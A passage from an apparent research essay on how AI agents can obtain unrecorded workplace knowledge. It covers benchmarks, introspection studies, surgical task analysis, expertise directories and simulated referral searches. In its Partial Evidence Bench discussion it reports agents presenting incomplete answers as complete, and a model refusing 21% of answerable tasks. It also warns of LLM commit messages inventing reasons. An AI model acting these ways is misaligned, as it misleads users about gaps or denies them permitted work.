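A company may have an accurate record that the agent isn't allowed to see. The payment engineer's report, for instance, might be in a restricted folder because it names the customers whose accounts the bank froze. The agent would then find the ticket and the code but not the reason, and might wrongly conclude that there was none.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) uses 72 tasks to test whether agents recognise when they lack permission to read a document they need for a complete answer. They lack that permission in 58 of the tasks. Each task has six invented documents about a company purchase, an audit or a security incident.

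In one task, the agent has to say whether a deal involving Westbridge MedTech should go ahead. In a memo, an adviser calls the deal supportable, and the public information shows no serious problem. A restricted memo reveals a liability that insurance doesn't cover, which is reason enough to stop. Based only on the documents it can read, the agent would recommend proceeding with caution. The correct response is to withhold a recommendation and report that it can't see the information on liabilities.

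Tallam mainly measures how often a system gives an apparently complete answer when important evidence is missing, without properly reporting the gap. A simple program that always answers from the documents it can see fails this way every time. Language models did much better. On the company purchases, Claude Haiku failed in 29% of the incomplete tasks and GPT-4o in 5%, while Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and a small Llama model never did. No model failed on the audits. Tallam tried only the three Claude models on the security incidents. None failed, but Haiku refused to answer 21% of the time when a partial answer would have been acceptable.

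A model could avoid this error without giving useful answers. The Llama model never presented an incomplete answer as complete on the purchases or the audits, but its answers scored only 0.42 out of 1 on the purchases and 0.33 on the audits, and it described what was missing less well than most of the other models did.

The low failure rates are encouraging, especially as stronger models have come out since. But the tasks contain a strong hint that something is missing. In the Westbridge case, an attentive agent can tell because a list of the work in progress includes a note that it excludes restricted material. Company search tools commonly leave out documents the user isn't allowed to open, without any notice. An agent would then see the same results as if those documents had never existed.

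### What a defender of records can reply

A defender can point out that the failures in Era by Eon look more like carelessness than missing information, because the agents searched least on the questions they did worst on. A company could tell its agents to check whether a project is still active, or whether an offer was still valid when the customer signed. Gruenbaum and colleagues also describe the missing knowledge as only "a handful of facts" of the kind an employee learns in the first weeks, such as which of two systems holds the amount that counts. They suggest giving agents a written store of such facts, though they haven't yet tested one. But somebody who knows the facts would have to write them down, so a defender who makes this reply partly concedes the case for interviewing staff.

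Reasons are also easier to find in organisations where people argue in writing. Linux developers, for example, review each other's changes on public mailing lists. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 600 of these discussions, all about memory management. For each decision, the model recorded the problem, the options with their advantages and drawbacks, the outcome and the reason for it. About 60% of the discussions involved a choice between reasonable designs, and 34% had a useful precedent in an earlier discussion.

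One of these choices was between two ways of wiping a large block of memory. One is faster, and the other lets the computer do other tasks in the meantime. Developers had weighed the same two advantages in an earlier discussion of a different change. The merged code shows only which option was chosen, while the emails also show the objections to it.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues then built DesignLore, which gives such precedents to an agent reviewing a new change. They tested it on 72 sets of proposed changes in which human reviewers had raised 79 design trade-offs. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of those trade-offs that an agent found with the share of its comments that were about one of them.

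| What the agent could use | Score |
|---|---|
| The code only | 0.173 |
| The code and similar old emails | 0.211 |
| DesignLore | 0.259 |

Past discussions helped, and they helped more once software had organised them. Processing 8,382 discussions cost about $325, far less than interviewing the developers would have. Much of the gain, though, came from a procedure that makes the agent list possible concerns and check each one against the current code. Without that step, the score was only 0.192. The check matters because an old decision may be a poor guide if the conditions behind it have changed.

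The scores are still low, and most of DesignLore's comments matched none of the trade-offs that reviewers raised, though some may have been sensible points that nobody thought of. The benchmark also includes only considerations that somebody wrote down, so it can't show how many others the developers had in mind.

A project's history helps agents write code as well as review it. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarised past pull requests and linked those that changed the same files, cited each other or were related in other ways. Following these links brought up 2.87 useful summaries out of every ten, compared with 1.24 when searching by meaning alone. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, the average success rate of six models rose from 69.2% to 72.9%.

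Some of that gain came from having two agents each write a solution and a third choose between them. With the model MiniMax M2.5, a single agent solved 76.4% of the tasks without the history and about 78% with it, while the full system solved 79.8%. The history alone therefore helped only a little, at least on problems where the code and the bug report already contain most of what an agent needs.

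The most ambitious reply is that agents could keep better records than people do. Stetsenko proposes that agents add a few labelled lines to every commit message, stating the constraints, which options were rejected and why, and warnings for whoever changes the code next. The message is permanently attached to the change, so there is no separate file to update, and the agent writes it while it still has the reasons available. Stetsenko suggests testing the idea by comparing two teams over six months, but has not reported any results.

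A company could also save everything an agent did while making a change. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that such records would show which files the agent read, what it tried and how it explained its decisions. But abandoned attempts and mistaken explanations could make the useful parts hard to find. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) warns that language models writing commit messages may invent details that aren't in the code. Their messages could fill the history with plausible but invented reasons that later agents mistake for the real ones.

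An agent can also record only the reasons it has. If the engineer had told an agent to lower the limit without mentioning the bank, even a careful note by the agent would have contained no more than the ticket did. And recording reasons from now on doesn't recover the reasons for the settings a company already has. If an engineer changed a limit a year ago after a phone call, that engineer's memory may be the only source.

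## Whether experts can say what they know

Interviewing staff in advance and asking them during a task both depend on people being able to give a true account of what they know. Polanyi thought such accounts were always incomplete. Later experiments suggest that people also sometimes explain themselves confidently but wrongly.

### Reasons people give for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

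In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. When they had been stuck for some minutes, he casually set one cord moving. Most then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped, even after persistent questioning. One psychology professor credited an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier gave some people a useless hint first, and all of them said that it had helped and the real one had not.

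In another experiment, women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Their estimates were very accurate for ratings of her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible. Other people, who had not read the file and only guessed how such details would affect somebody, gave nearly the same answers.

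Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked what caused a judgment work out a plausible cause instead of remembering the real one. The answer is right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

This is a serious problem for interviews, because a language model can also produce plausible causes. If an underwriter explains a refusal as an outsider would, the interview adds nothing to what the model could have written by itself. Nisbett and Wilson propose a useful standard, which is to credit people with awareness of a cause only if their reports are more accurate than an observer's guess.

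The experiments have weaknesses as evidence about experts. Most participants were students or shoppers, and few were doing work they knew well. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### Steps that surgeons leave out

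An expert's account may also be true but leave out a lot. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that surgical training relies heavily on surgeons' ability to describe a procedure completely. But research in several fields suggests that experts often omit their judgments and decisions.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) counted such omissions in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*. They filmed three surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through the recordings and asked the surgeons about their decisions. This is a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that includes the critical decision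 method. From the interviews, the researchers listed 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, such as how hard one can push without causing harm. They then checked how much of the list each surgeon had covered while teaching.

| What the surgeon described while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do at each step | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| How to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
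| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

Everything on the list came from interviews with these same surgeons, so at least one of them could state each item when asked. In Collins's terms, much of what they left out was relational. The list omits anything that all three also left out of their interviews. The study was also small, only one person analysed the interviews, and Sullivan and colleagues found no established list of steps to compare theirs with.

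*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. This time, three more surgeons helped establish a full list of actions and decisions. The three who taught the operation left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

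In that study, the surgeons covered 44% of the list when they described the operation without prompts at the start of an interview. With the interviewer's prompts, they covered 66%, though some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. A company that asks its staff to write down how they do their jobs will probably get coverage closer to the lower figure.

Asking better questions takes time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of one procedure took about 30 hours. They also cite research from other fields suggesting that a complete account needs two to five experts. Surgeon A described more than the others, but relying on one person is risky if each expert leaves out different things. The payment company may have no choice, since only one engineer dealt with the bank.

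### When people's accounts are reliable

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson, argues that people can report whatever they were paying attention to, because it passed through their short-term memory. Fast processes, such as recognising a face, leave only their result there, so people cannot report the steps that led to it.

Practice makes slow processes faster. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but leaves less trace of the intermediate steps. A beginner may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert no longer notices. A company that wants to know how its best fraud examiner works might also learn something from someone who joined the team last year.

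The theory implies that an interviewer should ask during the task or very soon afterwards, and about a particular occasion. If asked how they usually work, people have to generalise from a few cases they happen to remember. Interviewees should also be free to say that they don't know. In one study, a boy could tell which patterns meant he would win a game, but said he couldn't describe the difference. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that didn't fit the patterns.

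Ericsson and Simon think that most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson discuss asked questions that people could not answer from memory. Some questions came too late, and others were about what people would have done in other circumstances or why they had behaved differently from a group they had never seen. The stocking test has a similar difficulty, because the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers' choices. Ericsson and Simon also point out that, in Maier's results, everyone who remembered reaching the solution in more than one step also remembered the hint.

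People's reports agreed well with their behaviour when researchers asked at the right time. In a 1966 experiment, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each choice, and the reason fitted the choice in all but 2 of 1,962 cases. But sorting cards is much simpler than diagnosing a fault or judging a claim. Ericsson and Simon also conceded that nobody had yet directly tested their account on the kinds of judgment Nisbett and Wilson studied.

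The critical decision method follows only part of this advice. The interview concentrates on one event, but often takes place months later. Its what-if questions are about situations that never happened, so the answers can't be memories. They may still be useful, because a company often wants an expert's fresh judgment. But whoever writes the note for the agent should distinguish these judgments from the expert's memories.

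The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know "a host of personal historical facts", what they plan to do, and what they were paying attention to. The engineer's reason for deliberately lowering the retry limit is a fact of this kind, so the engineer would probably report it correctly.

The engineer's account of how they came to suspect the bank deserves more caution. They may say they noticed that all the customers used the same bank, when a colleague's passing remark gave them the idea, as the moving cord did in Maier's experiment. This matters less if the company checks past incidents to see whether complaints from customers of a single bank usually mean that the bank has frozen accounts. If they do, the sign is useful to an agent, whether or not the engineer relied on it at the time.

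### Inferring guidance from tutors' replies

A language model may be able to work out what experts do from examples of their work, without asking them to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using 700 maths tutoring conversations with young pupils. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake and comes with a novice tutor's real reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

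In one conversation, a pupil said that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, had 10 left. The novice called this a good try and gave the pupil a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

Cho and colleagues compared five conditions:

- **No guidance.**
- **Guidance from interviews.** Another research team had interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis. It turned their answers into three decisions: what kind of error the pupil made, which strategy to use, and what the strategy is for. Each decision comes with a list of options.
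- **Guidance from the model alone.** GPT-4o wrote down how expert teachers think without seeing any of the conversations.
- **Guidance inferred from examples, in three steps.** GPT-4o read 320 conversations with both the novices' and the experts' replies, and had to use the same number of steps as the interview guidance.
- **Guidance inferred from examples, in any form.** GPT-4o read the same conversations and could use as many steps as it liked.

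In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 other conversations. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human they sounded, and Cho and colleagues averaged the three scores. A useful reply helped pupils correct themselves instead of giving them the answer.

In the second experiment, people who had never tutored maths read one kind of guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. After exclusions, each condition had 85 to 99 people. Cho and colleagues measured how far these replies fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake, using only the scores for usefulness and caring.

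| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| From interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| From the model alone | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Inferred, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Inferred, in any form | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The guidance that GPT-4o inferred with no restriction on its form did best in both experiments. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with it than with the interview guidance. It also narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the interview guidance did. Novices who used it scored slightly above the experts, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

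The guidance from the interviews did no better than what GPT-4o wrote without seeing any examples. The interviews therefore added nothing measurable to an outsider's guess, which is the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

When GPT-4o saw only one to three conversations, the resulting replies varied in quality and scored near or below the experts' own. With many more conversations, scores levelled off above those of the experts.

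### What the inferred guidance improved

Because GPT-4o did the scoring, Cho and colleagues checked its scores against ratings from eight people who had tutored maths for an average of about three years. Six of them rated each of 40 replies without knowing which guidance it was based on. Their average ratings ranked the replies much as GPT-4o did (rank correlation 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was closer on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54), which matters more for learning.

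The main findings held when xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored the same replies, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each carried out the whole first experiment. They did not hold for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, whose replies scored higher with the interview guidance than with anything it had inferred.

The scores are still open to doubt, because GPT-4o rated the experts' own replies 0.675 points below the best condition and only about 0.04 points above the replies it wrote without guidance. Either GPT-4o could already reply to pupils about as well as expert teachers, or the scores don't measure some of what makes a teacher good.

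Compared with the interview guidance, the inferred guidance clearly improved only the tone of replies. It raised GPT-4o's score for caring by 0.448 points and for sounding human by 0.119. The score for usefulness rose by 0.170 points, which could be chance (p = 0.063). Novices' replies also became more caring, by 0.818 points, but not significantly more useful.

The wording of the two texts may explain the difference. The inferred guidance has eight steps, and the second is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which is easy to do. About 60% of the novices' replies in that condition began with something like "Good try". The interview guidance lists many possible strategies but gives little direct advice. "Encourage the student" is one of them, with no advice on when to choose it. The same four tutors might have given clearer instructions if asked how to advise a beginner. The comparison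 therefore shows only that this particular summary of interviews was less helpful, not that experts can't explain themselves.

Cho and colleagues also tried tips for tutors of any subject, taken from the websites of two American colleges. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with these tips as with the inferred guidance. One set of tips produced more caring replies, but the inferred guidance produced more useful ones, by 0.404 and 0.603 points. The difference in usefulness is better evidence that the model had learned something about teaching maths. A company may therefore need to study its experts to teach an agent the substance of their work, though perhaps not to teach it to be polite.

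The task was also narrow. The replies were a few sentences long, and no pupil read them, so the experiments don't show whether pupils would have learned more. The scores measure how well the guidance works, so they can't show that it describes how the experts thought, as the title claims.

### Skills and reasons in the payment example

A model can infer a skill from many examples of an expert using it. Cho and colleagues had hundreds of replies to different mistakes, so a model could find what the good ones had in common. The payment company may have records of several hundred incidents the engineer handled. From these, a model might work out which kinds of complaint led the engineer to call a bank and which the engineer treated as login problems, even if the engineer can't describe the difference. This gives employers a reason to record more of what their staff do.

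The retry limit is a different kind of problem, because the engineer changed it only once and set the same limit for every bank. Like the ticket, that change fits several possible reasons. Even hundreds of records of the engineer's other work wouldn't show which reason was right unless some of them involved a similar choice. A model could infer the reason if, for example, the engineer had set a separate limit for each of twenty banks and chosen a limit of two only for banks that freeze accounts.

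The engineer may give a reliable account of why they changed the limit, even if their account of how they recognise trouble at a bank is poor. So a company might learn more about the reason for the limit by asking the engineer, and more about the engineer's skill from the records.

Behaviour also includes habits that a company wouldn't want an agent to copy. A model trained on the shoppers' choices would learn their preference for the stockings on the right, which they denied having. That preference is real, but following it wouldn't help anyone choose better stockings. If purchasing staff tend to pick the last supplier on a list, an agent that learns from their decisions may do the same. Somebody has to judge which patterns reflect skill, and the experts may not recognise the patterns as their own.

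### Distilling a colleague's work materials

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that distils a person's chats, emails, documents, code-review comments and incident notes into an agent skill (guidance for AI agents). The motivating case is a colleague who is leaving and whose judgment would otherwise be lost.

The system writes two main files. One covers the person's work, including their technical standards, what they check in a review and their rules of thumb. For example, it might include an instruction for an agent reviewing code to check security and the handling of sensitive data before smaller matters. The other covers how the person writes and deals with people. An agent can use either file or both.

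Users can read and edit the files. They can also correct them in ordinary language, for example by objecting that "he would not say that". The software then records the situation, the wrong response and the right one. It keeps the earlier version so users can go back to it.

By May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, a sign of users' interest rather than the project's quality. Zhou, Liu and colleagues don't claim that the skills reproduce a person or improve anyone's work. They leave for later studies the question of whether a skill would catch the same problems in a review as the colleague it came from.

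At the payment company, such a system would have the ticket and perhaps some chat from the week of the incident. If none of this mentioned the bank, the system might mistake one change for a general habit and write that the engineer prefers low retry limits. An agent that followed this advice with other banks would lose payments unnecessarily. The engineer could correct the file, and might find it easier to spot a false statement than to think of everything worth mentioning. But a correction from someone else could make the file worse. Zhou, Liu and colleagues warn that corrections can introduce the editor's bias and make disputed material look more settled than it is.

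*mimeo* (2026) describes a similar system for well-known experts that uses public sources. The system checks quotations of at least 20 characters against the original text and drops any that don't match. The published description of COLLEAGUE.SKILL doesn't mention such a check. Checking quotations catches those the model invented, but not misinterpretations of real ones. A skill could quote the engineer's "lower retry limit" exactly and still give the wrong reason for it.

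## How an agent can find out who knows what

In the payment example, only one engineer knows why the retry limit is two. An agent has to find that engineer before it can ask, and the manager who gave it the task can't tell it where to look. The agent could use a directory of staff and what they know, or work out from old records who is likely to know. It could also ask one employee after another until somebody points it to the right person.

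### Experiments with radios

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested the value of knowing who knows what. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, the groups stayed together, and those who had trained alone formed new groups of three. Each group had to recall the procedure and then build a radio.

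The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang and colleagues concluded from videotapes of the groups at work that joint training helped mainly because it gave each group a transactive memory, the division of knowledge that Wegner had described in couples. They looked for three signs of such a memory: members specialised in different parts of the task, trusted each other's knowledge, and worked together smoothly. Lewis and Herndon warn that these signs mean little separately. For example, a group may work together smoothly just because it follows a strict plan.

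People who train together might perform better just because they get used to working in a group. To test this, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1996) trained some people in groups and then moved them into different ones. Those people did no better than people who had trained alone, so the benefit seems to come from knowing the particular colleagues they trained with.

Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) then tested whether people could get the same knowledge in writing. They trained some people alone and gave them written information about how good each member of their new group was at different parts of the task. The members could not discuss it beforehand. These groups performed about as well as groups that had trained together, and better than groups whose members had trained alone without this information.

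An agent is in much the same position as someone who trained alone, because it has the general skills for the job but has never worked with these colleagues. The experiment suggests that a written description can replace at least some of the experience of working together, which is encouraging for a company that wants to give its agents a directory.

But the information in the experiment was much better than what most companies have. The researchers had just seen each person do the task, and they described that person's skill at separate parts of it. A company directory usually lists job titles, teams and the skills that people say they have. "Payments" might describe dozens of employees, only one of whom has dealt with this bank. The groups also had only three members, who sat together and could correct a wrong impression within minutes.

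### When a directory is most useful

Lewis and Herndon expect a transactive memory to help most when a group has to carry out a practical operation, as surgical teams and air traffic controllers do, and somewhat less when it has to produce ideas or choose between options. They also expect more benefit when the work divides into parts that need different skills, when everyone has the same goal, and when an answer can be shown to be right or wrong. These are proposals for researchers to test, though they draw on earlier experiments.

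The question about the retry limit fits most of this description. It has a correct answer, and one person is far more likely than anyone else to know it. A directory would help less if the agent wanted to know whether customers will like a new payment page, because several people would have reasonable opinions and none of them could prove the others wrong.

Even with a perfect directory, an agent might find the right person and still fail to get the answer. Lewis and Herndon describe a 2007 experiment by Lewis and others with groups that had lost one member and gained another. Errors in how members passed on and retrieved knowledge explained the groups' poor performance, while gaps in their knowledge of who knew what did not.

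### Inferring expertise from traces

Somebody has to keep a written directory up to date, but a system can instead infer what people know from the traces their work leaves. David McDonald and Mark Ackerman, who had earlier worked on Answer Garden, built an early system of this kind, Expertise Recommender, around 2000. They had studied a company that made medical software. As a rule of thumb, developers there who needed help with a program asked whoever had changed it last, because that person probably remembered it best.

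Expertise Recommender applied this rule automatically by searching the history of changes. For customers' problems, it searched the support records for similar cases and suggested the people who had dealt with them. It could then narrow the list to people in the asker's department or people the asker already knew. The system therefore separated finding who was likely to know from choosing whom the asker should approach.

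The rule about the last change works in the original payment example. The code history shows which engineer lowered the limit, even after that engineer has moved to another team. The agent already had this information and only needed a reason to use it. But small changes to the example would make the same trace, or another one, point to the wrong person.

| Trace | Why it suggests knowledge | How it could mislead the payment agent |
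|---|---|---|
| Last person to change the file | They worked on it most recently | A colleague has since tidied up the layout of the whole file |
| Person who closed similar tickets | They solved the problem before | A support worker closed the tickets after the engineer had phoned through the answer |
| Person named most often in chat about the bank | Others connect them with the subject | A sales manager keeps complaining about the bank |
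| Person who wrote the document | They understood it well enough to explain it | An assistant typed up notes from a meeting |

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by reading the traces instead of counting them. It can look for the person who changed the line with the limit, rather than anyone who edited the file, and check whether that change affected how the system works. It can also read a ticket to see where the answer came from.

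Reading the records more closely doesn't help an agent find people who leave few traces in them. An engineer who solves problems by phone may know the bank better than anyone and hardly appear in them, while a colleague who writes long messages looks like the expert. Someone who has just struggled with a problem for a week also leaves more traces than someone who could have solved it in ten minutes.

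Common office software already uses traces in this way. *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents* (Hopf, Nahr and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the messaging program Slack can find colleagues who are discussing similar topics and suggest bringing them into a conversation. This is a reasonable start, but people also discuss topics they know little about, often because they are looking for someone who knows more.

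Current agents can struggle even with simple questions about staff. In Era by Eon, no agent could correctly name the engineer with the most open work. Judging who understands a subject best is harder, because no field in any system records this.

### A chatbot that asks people what they are doing

Software can also fill the gaps in the traces by asking. Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a LLM-Based Organizational Activity Awareness System with Self-Refining Prompts*, built a chatbot for Slack that does both. It works like this:

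1. The chatbot reads recent messages in the team's channels to see what each person seems to be working on.
2. About once a week, it asks each person how that work is going. A conversation usually takes four or five exchanges.
3. A day later, it combines the answers with the channel messages in a report on every project and every member, and sends the report to the whole team.

Seven members of a small start-up linked to a university laboratory used it for four rounds in May 2025. They rated their understanding of each other's work from 1 to 7 before the first round, halfway through and after the last.

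| Statement | Before | Halfway | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who is involved in which projects or fields | 2.57 | 4.29 | 5.57 |
| Members work together with an understanding of each other's activities | 2.14 | 3.29 | 5.00 |
| I know what specialised knowledge each member has | 2.71 | 4.14 | 5.43 |
| I know what I should do within the organisation | 3.14 | 4.14 | 5.43 |

All four averages rose a lot, but only the first change was statistically significant (p = 0.031). With seven people, the rise for specialised knowledge could be chance (p = 0.125). The study had no comparison team without the chatbot, and people may learn about each other's work over a few weeks anyway. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood their colleagues. Ito and colleagues did not check whether those beliefs were correct, which matters more to someone who acts on them.

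The chatbot's mistakes show how traces can mislead. It treated each Slack channel as one project. When a project had no channel of its own, the chatbot asked about loosely related activities, and the reports misrepresented the organisation. It also sometimes confused who had done what, or mistook last week's meeting for today's. An agent that used such a report as a directory might ask someone about work they never did.

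The reports also contained less about people who gave brief replies. Only a little over half of the 124 replies that Ito and colleagues examined included specific information useful to the organisation. Members still rated the reports' accuracy and usefulness at 5.5 out of 7, so an imperfect picture of a team may be better than none. However, a newly started agent can't recognise a wrong entry as a colleague often can.

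### Directories that agents keep about each other

Some designers now give groups of AI agents a transactive memory of their own. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMA-Mem, a memory system that keeps a profile of each agent, listing its specialisms, how well it does each type of task, which agents it has worked with, and its overall success rate. The system updates the profiles after every task and uses them to divide up the next one. It also records which combinations of agents suit which kinds of work.

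The success rate is the share of attempted tasks that an agent has completed successfully. It is easy to calculate when software scores every task, as it did in the tests. A company that rated its staff this way could badly misjudge them. The engineer everyone calls when a bank does something strange gets the hardest cases, so might have a lower success rate than a colleague who handles only routine failures. Somebody who has solved one problem out of one would also rank above somebody who has solved 45 out of 50.

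Wu and colleagues tested LLMA-Mem with four language models on coding, research and database tasks. Over a long series of tasks, agents performed better with LLMA-Mem than with no memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, by 0.27 to 5.92 points on a scale of 100. But the system also stores past experiences and the procedures it derives from them. Wu and colleagues did not test the profiles of who knows what separately, so the results don't show how much the profiles contributed.

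*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, by Kim, He and colleagues (2026), uses "transactive memory" in a different sense. In their system, agents put records of how they carried out tasks into a shared store, and other agents retrieve them. This improved performance and reduced the number of steps in two simulated environments. But an agent using the store reads what another agent did and never has to choose whom to ask. A store of this kind also can't supply knowledge that exists only in an employee's head.

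A directory that includes both people and agents would have to direct agents to people and people to agents. Hopf and colleagues studied MobileCoach, a platform whose conversational agents help patients and health professionals with health and lifestyle changes. They argue that people and agents can form a joint transactive memory. People treat an agent as part of it only if the agent is good enough for the task. Otherwise they use it as an external aid, like a notebook. Staff who regarded a payment agent as a colleague might send it news about the bank unprompted.

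### Asking around in a simulated company

A newcomer without a directory can ask a colleague, who may say "I don't know, but try Maria". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could find information this way. The agent had to write a description of a data table, including what each column meant, by interviewing employees played by language models.

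Each simulated company began with one employee who knew everything about the table. Zuin and colleagues treated each column as a separate fact and let the facts spread between acquaintances as an infection would. People gradually became less likely to pass a fact on, according to the formula

β(*t*) = β₀ × e^(−γ*t*)

Here β₀ is the initial rate at which people pass on a fact, *t* is the time elapsed, and γ sets how quickly the rate falls. If γ is 0.5, the rate drops to 37% of its starting value after two periods and 8% after five. When the spreading stopped, some employees knew several columns, some knew one and others knew none.

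The agent then went through these steps:

1. It started with a randomly chosen employee at the bottom of the hierarchy, so as not to trouble senior staff unnecessarily.
2. It asked a question about the table and used the reply to update its description.
3. It scored the description from 0 to 10, listed what was missing, and decided whether to continue with the same person.
4. If an employee mentioned somebody who might know more, the agent moved that person to the top of its list.

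The simulation made referral possible in two ways. The agent knew the company's formal hierarchy from the start, but not who was friendly with whom. Each simulated employee received a description of their acquaintances, including some of what those people knew about the table.

Zuin and colleagues ran 864 simulations with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, varying the size and shape of the company and how far the facts had spread. In 820 of them, or 94.9%, the final description mentioned every column. In the other 44, it mentioned about 77% on average. The amount of work involved depended heavily on the size of the company.

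| Employees | Contacts per run | Runs in which the agent reached the original expert | Agent's final score for its own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.7 | 48% | 7.6 |
| 75 | 26.7 | 28% | 7.6 |
| 200 | 36.1 | 14% | 7.1 |

Informal friendships shortened the search. When employees had no friendships beyond the formal hierarchy, the agent needed 36.3 contacts on average, counting repeated visits to the same person. With the largest number of friendships, it needed 15.4. More friendships meant the facts had spread further and employees knew more people to recommend.

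Even 15 contacts is a lot for one table. Each one interrupts somebody, and most of those people know little or none of the answer. A company is unlikely to accept so many interruptions every time an agent is about to change a setting, although it might if the agent stored the result for others to use.

### Scattered facts and a single expert

The study's title refers to tacit knowledge, but its simulated employees had none in Polanyi's sense. A person can state the meaning of a column in a sentence, and each employee's instructions contained the relevant facts in words. The agent had to collect scattered, unrecorded facts. By contrast, an expert's skill at recognising a suspicious complaint doesn't pass whole from one employee to another, and an agent can't assemble it by asking ten people for a piece each.

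The 94.9% is also generous, because the agent already knew the table's name and columns, so a description could mention every column without explaining any of them correctly. Zuin and colleagues therefore compared the explanations with the originals. The explanations averaged only 0.17 on METEOR, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how far two texts use the same words or synonyms.

A good paraphrase can get a low METEOR score, so the low score doesn't mean that the explanations were mostly wrong. A language model that compared them with the originals gave them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness, but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent used its own assessment to decide what else to ask, but its scores were a poor guide to how closely its text matched the original, with a rank correlation of 0.26. When it could see the original description, it lowered its average score from 7.43 to 6.75.

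Zuin and colleagues consider it a strength that the agent seldom needed the original expert. Descriptions were about equally faithful whether or not it had reached that person. An agent can do without the expert when the knowledge has spread to other people. But the engineer may be the only person who knows the reason for the retry limit, and then the agent has to reach that engineer even if it has heard from 35 others.

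However, the 14% is not an estimate of how often an agent would succeed at that. The agent could stop once it was satisfied with what it had, so in many runs it had no reason to continue to the expert. It reached the expert more often when facts had spread less. For example, it did so in 41% of runs without informal friendships. A test in which only one employee knew the answer would be closer to the payment case.

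The researchers are now trying the method with real employees at Kunumi, the company where they work. They mention better documentation as a preliminary result but give no figures.

### Six specialists who never refer

Hsu and Lu (2026) describe a much less helpful organisation in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*. Their test environment, Incognita, uses 18 tasks from an existing test of customer service for an online shop, such as returning an item or changing an address. They kept the tasks but changed how the agent could get information and have things done.

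- **Direct access.** The agent talks to the customer and uses all the shop's tools itself.
- **One known intermediary.** The agent has no tools. A simulated employee called Vega has all of them and handles every kind of request.
- **Six undeclared specialists.** Six simulated employees, called Aster, Boreal, Cygnus, Dorian, Elara and Fenn, share the same tools. The agent gets only their names.

In the last arrangement, cancelling an order might require the agent to get through these steps:

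1. Elara finds the customer's number from an email address.
2. Aster looks up the customer's account and lists the orders on it.
3. Dorian checks whether the order is still pending.
4. Fenn repeats the details, waits for the agent to confirm them, and cancels the order.

The agent has to discover who does what. The specialists answer a broad question with one neutral sentence about their work, and refuse anything outside their own area. Their instructions also forbid them to refer the agent to anyone else, so asking the wrong person doesn't lead the agent to the right one.

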